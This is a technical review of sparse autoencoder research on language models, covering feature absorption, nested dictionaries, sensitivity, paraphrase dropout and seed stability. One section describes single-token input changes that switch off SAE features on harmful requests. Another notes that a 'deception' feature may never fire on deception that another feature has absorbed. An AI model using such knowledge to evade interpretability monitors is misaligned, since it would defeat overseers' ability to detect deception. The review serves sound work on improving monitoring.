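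One feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

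Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much less confident that the first letter was S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction before setting the feature to zero, the effect was no longer significant. So the "short" feature had taken over the S feature's role for this word. They call this *feature absorption*.

Absorption is a harmful form of *feature splitting*, in which a concept breaks up into several features. Splitting can be harmless, as when one dictionary had separate features for uppercase and lowercase L, which a user who finds both can combine. But absorption leaves gaps in the general feature that look arbitrary, and a user can't see them by reading only the texts on which that feature fires.

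Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The measured rates are probably too low, because they include only cases where the main feature did not fire at all and one other feature clearly dominated.

### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents "starts with S" and the second represents "short". The word "snake" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) keeps the two concepts separate. An absorbing dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its encoder row for the S feature is (1, −1), which gives zero on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

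| Word | Strengths, separate dictionary | Total | Strengths, absorbing dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | S: 1, short: 0 | 1 | S: 1, short: 0 | 1 |
| short | S: 1, short: 1 | 2 | S: 0, short: 1 | 1 |

If 10 of 100 S words are "short", the strengths add up to 110 in the separate dictionary and 100 in the absorbing one. The L1 penalty therefore favours absorption. Many SAEs require every direction to have length 1, which raises the strength on "short" to 1.41 in the absorbing dictionary. The total is then about 104, still less than 110.

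Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. If the "short" feature takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, the expected total strength is

p(2 − δ) + q

Here p is the share of texts with both concepts, and q is the share with only the general one. The total falls steadily as δ rises to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their K places for another concept. The researchers found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

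Absorption can also be partial. In one artificial example where the strength of the general concept varied, the general concept's feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific concept was also present. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature stopped firing.

A low reconstruction error does not rule out absorption, because the reconstruction still contains the S direction, now through another feature. A probe that combines both features can recover it, which may be one reason SAE probes with many features came closer to raw-activation probes than single features did.

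A sparsity penalty can also remove the specific concepts and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. Suppose k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are active together, and each differs from their shared direction by an amount α. Representing them all with the shared direction adds kα² to the error but uses k − 1 fewer active features. If the penalty is λ per active feature, this lowers the sum of error and penalty when λ > α²k/(k − 1).

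### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka SAEs*, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features whose first 2,048 features also had to rebuild each activation on their own. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720:

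L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. If the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later, the S feature can no longer fail to fire on "short" without increasing the reconstruction error, because the smallest dictionary's reconstruction would then lack the S direction.

On the first-letter test, with an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one feature per letter on average, instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

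The nested dictionaries also make an SAE more likely to mix correlated concepts in one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that this happens when an SAE has too few features. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts, the second of which occurred only with the first, and the feature's direction included some of the second concept. This reduces the squared error because the mixed direction reconstructs inputs fairly well whether they contain the first concept alone or both. Mixing gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wider ones, so the narrow inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption but increase mixing. Changing the weight of each level in the loss improved the balance but did not remove either problem.

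It is less clear whether Matryoshka SAEs are better overall. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two measures of how well an SAE isolates concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that both measures can get worse as an SAE trains and advises against using them. It did not examine the absorption measure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known concepts, ranks Matryoshka SAEs first at recovering those concepts. But when Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs.

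Newer designs include *C²R* (2026), which adds a training penalty meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns general and specific features as a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* also cautions that a feature that fires whenever another one does may not represent a more general concept, since it may simply fire on almost everything.

### New texts that resemble the old ones

The first-letter test needs a concept with known answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works without such answers or even a description of the feature:

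1. They ran 2 million tokens through the model and collected 15 short passages on which the feature fired.
2. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new passages with the same properties.
3. They measured the share of new passages on which the feature fired.

Leaving out the description makes a failure easier to interpret. If a feature does not fire on a text written from its description, the problem could be in either the feature or the description.

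Of 10,000 features sampled from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, 2,061 were suitable for the test. Most had high sensitivity, but some that were easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Eight never fired, though for three of these the new passages may have been the reason, because they began with the words meant to trigger the feature.

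The new passages might have lacked what the original ones had in common. To check this, human judges, including members of the research team, compared 102 passages with a feature's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They also rated 83% of the passages that had activated the feature as indistinguishable. For these features, at least, poorly generated text was usually not the reason the feature failed to fire.

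Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with dictionary size in smaller SAEs of seven designs. One of these designs, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces absorption, but that may not be enough to prevent the decline. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

These averages cover only the easier features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The decline remained when they changed the second criterion or adjusted for how often features fire, but the test provides little evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long context.

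High sensitivity on this test does not contradict the poor AxBench results for features chosen by their labels. AxBench tested features on the concept in the label, while this test uses whatever the feature's own examples have in common. A "dog" feature that fires only on named breeds could pass this test because GPT-4.1-mini would write test texts about named breeds, but it would miss most of the headlines about dogs that an editor wants to find.

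### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

In September 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared "rare" features, which were active on 0.5–5% of activation vectors, with "common" ones, which were active on at least half. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised K from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

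To find out which change was responsible, they trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of K. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare features.

| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The choice of K caused these misses, because a TopK SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring features, however small the gap to the next one. With K = 128, the gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped was less than 0.01 on 54% of texts, compared with 10% for K = 32. Rare features tended to be close to this cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it. One feature ranked 128th on the original text but 155th on the paraphrase, so it no longer fired. Across all active features, those nearest the cutoff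 stopped firing 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Reconstruction improved as K rose, so choosing K by reconstruction error would have made rare features less reliable.

This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with L0, but the two studies covered different features. In the million-feature SAE that Tian and colleagues examined in detail, 107 features were active per token, so the average feature fired on about 0.01% of tokens. That is far below the 0.5% at which Huang and colleagues began to count a feature as rare. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations before testing for dropout, although the SAEs had been trained on single tokens. Averaging greatly weakens a feature that responds to one word.

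The proposed repair adds a term to the training loss. For each feature i that is active on the original text, the program looks up the feature's score aᵢ on the paraphrase and compares it with B, a soft average of the scores of the eight features just below the cutoff:

penalty = λ × average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

The penalty is zero only if each feature beats these competitors by at least γ. On the texts used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.585 to 0.707. On new texts, it rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Simply forcing apart the scores on either side of the cutoff reduced sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

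Even after the repair, rare features did not fire on about 45% of the new paraphrases. The benefit was much smaller on a Qwen model (from 0.929 to 0.946), and on Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639. Much of the gain also seems to have had little to do with meaning. The share of active features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between this share and the share that stayed active on a mismatched paraphrase rose only from 0.238 to 0.248.

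Not every dropout is a fault. Some features represent a particular word or grammatical form, and should go silent when a paraphrase removes it.

### Deliberate changes to the input

A monitor may also face someone who chooses wording to evade it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025; published at EACL 2026), Li, Srinivas and colleagues used an automated search to find single-token changes that altered which features were active. On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, the altered text shared only about 20–30% of its most active features with the original. When the search targeted a single feature, it succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features in most settings, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch the feature off.

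Probes on the raw activations still detected the topic or harmfulness of nearly all the altered texts. Their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the language model's representation had not changed much. But this does not show that probes are hard to fool, because the search was designed to change the SAE's features, not the probes' outputs.

Ordinary changes had a smaller effect. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in active features by about 30%, but never switched the individually selected features on or off. Li and colleagues had selected the most active features for the switching-off test, so their staying on agrees with the finding that features far from the cutoff are more stable. The texts were short, usually 5 to 30 tokens, so one word was a substantial part of each.

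Storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which companies often do to make it cheaper to run, can change how features respond to the same text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same SAE to Gemma 2 2B before and after reducing the bits. With 7-bit weights, the model predicted text slightly better than the original on the main test, but 18.7% of the active features had a correlation of 0.9 or less with their original activity. With 6-bit weights, the figure was 48.7%. Anyone who measures a feature's sensitivity on the original model therefore needs to measure it again on the version in use.

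### How much a silent feature shows

Suppose an editor has 1,000 labelled texts, of which 50 contain a concept. A feature fires on 30 of those and on 10 others.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Concept absent | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The feature's precision is 30/40 = 0.75 and its sensitivity is 30/50 = 0.60. Its false-positive rate, the share of texts without the concept on which it fires, is 10/950, or about 0.011. Estimating the concept's prevalence by counting the texts on which the feature fires gives 4%, while the true figure is 5%.

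The editor can use these rates to correct the count in a new, unlabelled file:

prevalence = (share of texts on which the feature fires − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the feature fires on 70 of 1,000 new texts, the estimated share of texts containing the concept is (0.07 − 0.011) / (0.60 − 0.011), or about 10%. Multiplying the 70 texts by the old precision and dividing by the sensitivity would give 8.75%, which is too low because precision rises when a concept becomes more common.

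The correction is only as accurate as the measured sensitivity. With 50 positive texts, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 0.46 to 0.72, so the corrected prevalence ranges from 8% to 13%. If the new texts use different wording and the true sensitivity has dropped to 0.40, the correct prevalence is 15%.

Monitoring often involves judging a single text. A text from the labelled file has a 5% chance of containing the concept. If the feature does not fire on it, the chance falls to 20/960, or 2.1%. This is a much smaller drop than a clear feature label might lead someone to expect.

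Checking more texts may not help, because absorption makes misses systematic. If misses were independent, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.60 would miss all of ten relevant texts only about once in 10,000 times. But the S feature never fires on "short", so ten texts containing "short" are no better than one. Similarly, if a model's deception always takes a form that another feature has absorbed, a "deception" feature might never fire on it. Sensitivity to hidden deception is also hard to measure, because that requires examples in which people know the model was deceiving them.

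### Missed cases in discovery

The editor's table also shows how much misses weaken the patterns that a discovery method searches for. If a feature's errors are unrelated to the outcome once one knows whether the concept is present, then

correlation of feature with outcome = correlation of concept with outcome × correlation of feature with concept

In the example, the feature's correlation with the concept is 0.66. If the concept has a correlation of 0.10 with clicks, the feature's correlation with clicks is only 0.066, and the editor needs about 2.3 times as many headlines to detect it as reliably.

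Systematic misses can also change what the editor finds. Suppose surprise raises clicks, but a "shocking" feature has absorbed part of the "surprise" feature. The search may then select the "shocking" feature, leading to a hypothesis about one word instead of the broader concept. Labeling new headlines could confirm that those with "shocking" get more clicks without revealing that other surprising headlines do too. Absorption increases with dictionary size, so the small dictionaries in HypotheSAEs may have less of it than large general-purpose ones, but they are more likely to mix surprise with whatever often accompanies it.

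## Reliability test: whether retraining finds the same features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a *seed*. If a dictionary contains the language model's own concepts, a second training run with another seed should find the same ones. In the first large comparison, two runs shared only 30–42% of their features. Later studies found more overlap for common concepts and for some SAE designs, but also that different runs can produce the same wrong features.

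### Matching features

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 of one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 of another. To match them, researchers measure the cosine similarity between every feature direction in the first dictionary and every one in the second. They can then match each feature with its nearest neighbour, which allows several features to share a match, or use the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A matched pair usually counts as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7.

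The similarities in this example are made up.

| First run | Second run: A | Second run: B | Second run: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions dogs | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| asks a question | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| mentions money | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, questions and money both match B, and all three features pass the threshold. The Hungarian algorithm can use B only once. It matches money to B and questions to C, because 0.72 + 0.60 is more than 0.75 + 0.40, so questions fails and only two features pass. Under both rules, only dogs passes at a threshold of 0.8, and all three features pass at 0.6.

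*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that the two rules give nearly the same result on real dictionaries. The threshold matters more, and no value is obviously right. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.16. But at that threshold, two features that count as the same can be about 46 degrees apart.

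Two features with similar directions may also behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed the matching feature found by another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. Li counted the effects as the same if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12–70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

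### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

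The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run fired on word fragments, often in other languages. A single run therefore misses many interpretable features.

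Features overlapped less between training runs when dictionaries were larger or TopK SAEs had a higher K, and more when training was longer. Overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may come partly from their shared starting point.

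Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and computed

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a matching feature) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the test compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. Few features had rates in the middle. About half were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%. The table compares several designs on the same layer.

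| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 design was the most stable but reconstructed activations less well. A higher K improved reconstruction and reduced stability.

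Gerasimov and colleagues also found that most of the stable features disappeared when they trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights instead of trained ones. Descriptions of features from a random model can still score well, as they did in Heap and colleagues' tests, so comparing training runs can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in description scores.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) tests whether stability can be predicted from a single run, which would avoid the compute needed for retraining. Lim and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, with three seeds. About 64% of features were stable at K = 64 and 56% at K = 128, but only 3% at K = 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. At K = 64, six simple statistics predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.87. The best single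 predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions came back more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. These were mostly real matches, since the paired features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

### The wrong number of active features

An SAE's features can be unreliable because of its L0 as well as its seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE mixes concepts if its L0 is lower than the number of concepts usually present.

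Suppose "mentions dogs" has the direction (1, 0) and "asks a question" has (0, 1). Half of all questions are about dogs, and the SAE may use only one feature per headline. A pure question feature reconstructs other questions perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on questions about dogs, for an average of 0.5. A feature tilted to (0.53, 0.85) leaves an error of 0.28 on other questions and 0.11 on questions about dogs, for an average of about 0.19. Because training reduces the average error, it pushes the question feature to be partly about dogs.

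Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct but others were mixed. A feature can also include a negative amount of a concept that rarely occurs with its own. The paper's example is a "French poetry" feature that contains some negative "Harry Potter".

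When the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising the L0 to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the features, but lowering it from too high a value did.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. To estimate it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average overlap between feature directions:

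c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features

Mixed features share concepts, so their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the overlap measure c was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c indicated an L0 of about 200, where probes that used only a few features also worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The estimate of the best L0 is rough. For one layer of Gemma, c was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, so c is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. Some features seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits the whole dictionary.

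### The atomic theory

If features change with the seed, the size of the dictionary and the L0, one might conclude that no true set exists. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued in their theory of atomic features that such a set could exist and still produce this variation. The theory starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for text x. The M columns of A are the directions of the *atoms*, or basic concepts, and z(x) contains their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero for any text. The theory also assumes that there is a constant γ > 0 such that

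‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

This means that two different combinations of K atoms never give the same vector.

Peng and colleagues proved that if the texts are varied enough, the atomic dictionary is the most efficient. No dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M features in total must use at least 2K features for some texts to describe every vector exactly.

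A real SAE has too few features for all the atoms and reconstructs only approximately. The *recovery principle* describes what it should learn anyway. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and number the atoms from most to least common. The total frequency of the atoms beyond the first m is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

A well-trained dictionary of m features recovers atom i whenever

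pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on m or M. The dictionary recovers any atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms it has no room for. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms while keeping the common ones.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A person with a tiny vocabulary might use one word for the pair. Describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" become more efficient.

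The theorem requires the right K and a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two atoms, each must also occur reasonably often without the other. A further theorem covers general concepts that are present whenever their specific versions are. If atom frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, though simulated SAEs recovered many more.

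The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries recover both general concepts and their specific versions.

### Tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. The table shows the share of features with a match in every larger dictionary and, for Gemini, the share with a match in a second run of the same size.

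| Features | In every larger dictionary, Gemini | In every larger dictionary, Nemotron | In a second run, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted in all five larger ones. When Peng and colleagues compared how strongly the features fired on each text instead of their directions, the share fell to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But agreement between seeds dropped sharply in the largest dictionary tested, so Paulo and Belrose's finding holds here too. Rarer concepts may be harder to recover, or training may settle on different solutions for them.

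To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26–59% of their features. For PCA directions, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, which makes shared features more likely, but two pairs had no datasets in common.

The third test used three hierarchies: letter prefixes, places and the classification of species. On average, single features recovered every level best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in large ones. The table shows how often the Gemini feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with four specific beginnings.

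| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues call the learned mixtures *molecules*. In the dictionary of 2,048 features, one feature was roughly 0.84 times the "ap" direction plus 0.34 times the "a" direction. It fired on "ap" words while the general "a" feature did not, much as in absorption. The largest dictionary had separate features for both. However, the dip for "a" disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same K as the largest. The general feature therefore probably returned more because of the higher K than because of the larger size, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results.

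The first test is also limited because molecules can pass it. If the pure "a" and "ap" directions are nearly at right angles, the mixed feature has a similarity of about 0.84 to the pure "ap" feature, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold even though it combines two concepts. Peng and colleagues also treated the features of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and nobody has established that those features are pure.

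The study tested only text embeddings and left for future work the activations inside language models, where Paulo and Belrose found little agreement. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg co-wrote both this study and the 2025 argument for using SAEs for discovery, so the study is not independent support for that argument.

### Consistent sparse coding

Some researchers have tried to make training more reproducible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. They reported that TopK SAEs on language model activations could reach an average similarity of 0.80 over all matched pairs. This is compatible with the 42% found earlier, because weak matches also count toward the average.

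Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Beyond SAEs* that the encoder was part of the problem. It estimates the feature strengths in a single step, and errors in these estimates distort the directions. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder and solves for each input's strengths separately by minimising the usual sum of squared error and L1 penalty. It then recalculates the active strengths without the penalty to correct the shrinkage, and then updates the directions. A further penalty keeps features that fire together from becoming near copies.

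Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL and six SAE designs with three seeds each on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and two vision models. Between runs, matched ConSDL directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE design on each measure.

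Better agreement did not make the features better detectors. On the 113 tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes using five ConSDL features had an average AUC of 0.78 on Pythia and 0.79 on GPT-2, compared with 0.80 on both models for TopK. ConSDL also takes more compute, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

Gerasimov and colleagues took a simpler approach, in which they pooled the features of several ordinary SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well, but the method requires many training runs.

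### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data an SAE needs before its features settle. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that matching by encoder and matching by decoder paired a feature with the same partner, however weak the match. "Shared" also requires the encoder and decoder similarities to both exceed 0.7.

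| Design | Activations | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The smallest BatchTopK dictionary had either two thirds of the reference features or almost none, depending on how a match is defined. The looser definition is too generous. For example, it matched a ReLU feature for medical topics with one that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

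After 25 to 50 million activations, reconstruction was close to the reference in many settings, but more than half of the features were still different, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the features have stabilized. Even this level of agreement between features may be an overestimate. In two of the three matched pairs the paper lists, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

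More data kept improving agreement, but Ghosh and colleagues proved convergence only on the assumption that training finds the best dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features. The learned features depend on the random seed, which gives reason to doubt both assumptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues used different seeds in their main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

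### Whether an unstable feature can be a true discovery

For discoveries about texts, a feature only has to suggest a hypothesis that holds up on new data. Suppose one training run produces a feature for surprise and the next does not. If people label new headlines for surprise and the surprising ones get more clicks, the finding is true even if retraining rarely produces that feature again. Training several dictionaries could then be useful because each may suggest hypotheses that the others miss.

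A feature that appears in only one run is weaker evidence about the language model, but it can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but features for the other 20, which were also real, reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the same plane but divided it differently, because any point in a plane can be written as a sum of two directions in many ways.

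The unstable features of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. They were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the dimensions found in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

Most unstable features were also less important. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and text prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. An unstable feature is therefore more likely to represent a minor detail of spelling or punctuation than a major concept. However, an auditor may be looking for a rare concept, and the recovery principle does not guarantee that it will be found.

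### Why agreement is not proof

Runs can agree on features that are wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary whatever the seed, so every run may learn similar mixtures of features. Choosing the K that gives the most agreement could make this worse, because TopK runs agree more at low K. In most of these studies, the runs also use the same data in the same order, so they may agree because of quirks in that data.

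Duplicate features can also raise agreement. When Choi and colleagues left out both the recalculation and the penalty on similar features, the average similarity between runs on one vision model rose from 0.78 to 0.84. But only 25% of that dictionary's features were usable, because most of the others were near copies. On artificial data, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and strengths (0.99), though Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

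*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, recommends that researchers report how stable features are across random seeds and test what features do by intervening on them. It also recommends describing an SAE's features as one valid approximation, since other sets of features may reconstruct the activations equally well.

Agreement between runs is an even weaker measure of what the dictionaries miss. If a model uses 1,000 concepts and every run recovers the same 300 common ones, agreement is 100% but the dictionaries cover only 30% of the concepts. The recovery principle makes such gaps likely, because dictionaries of the same size trained on the same data should all tend to learn the same common atoms. More runs can reveal concepts that one dictionary missed by chance, but not concepts too rare for any run to learn.
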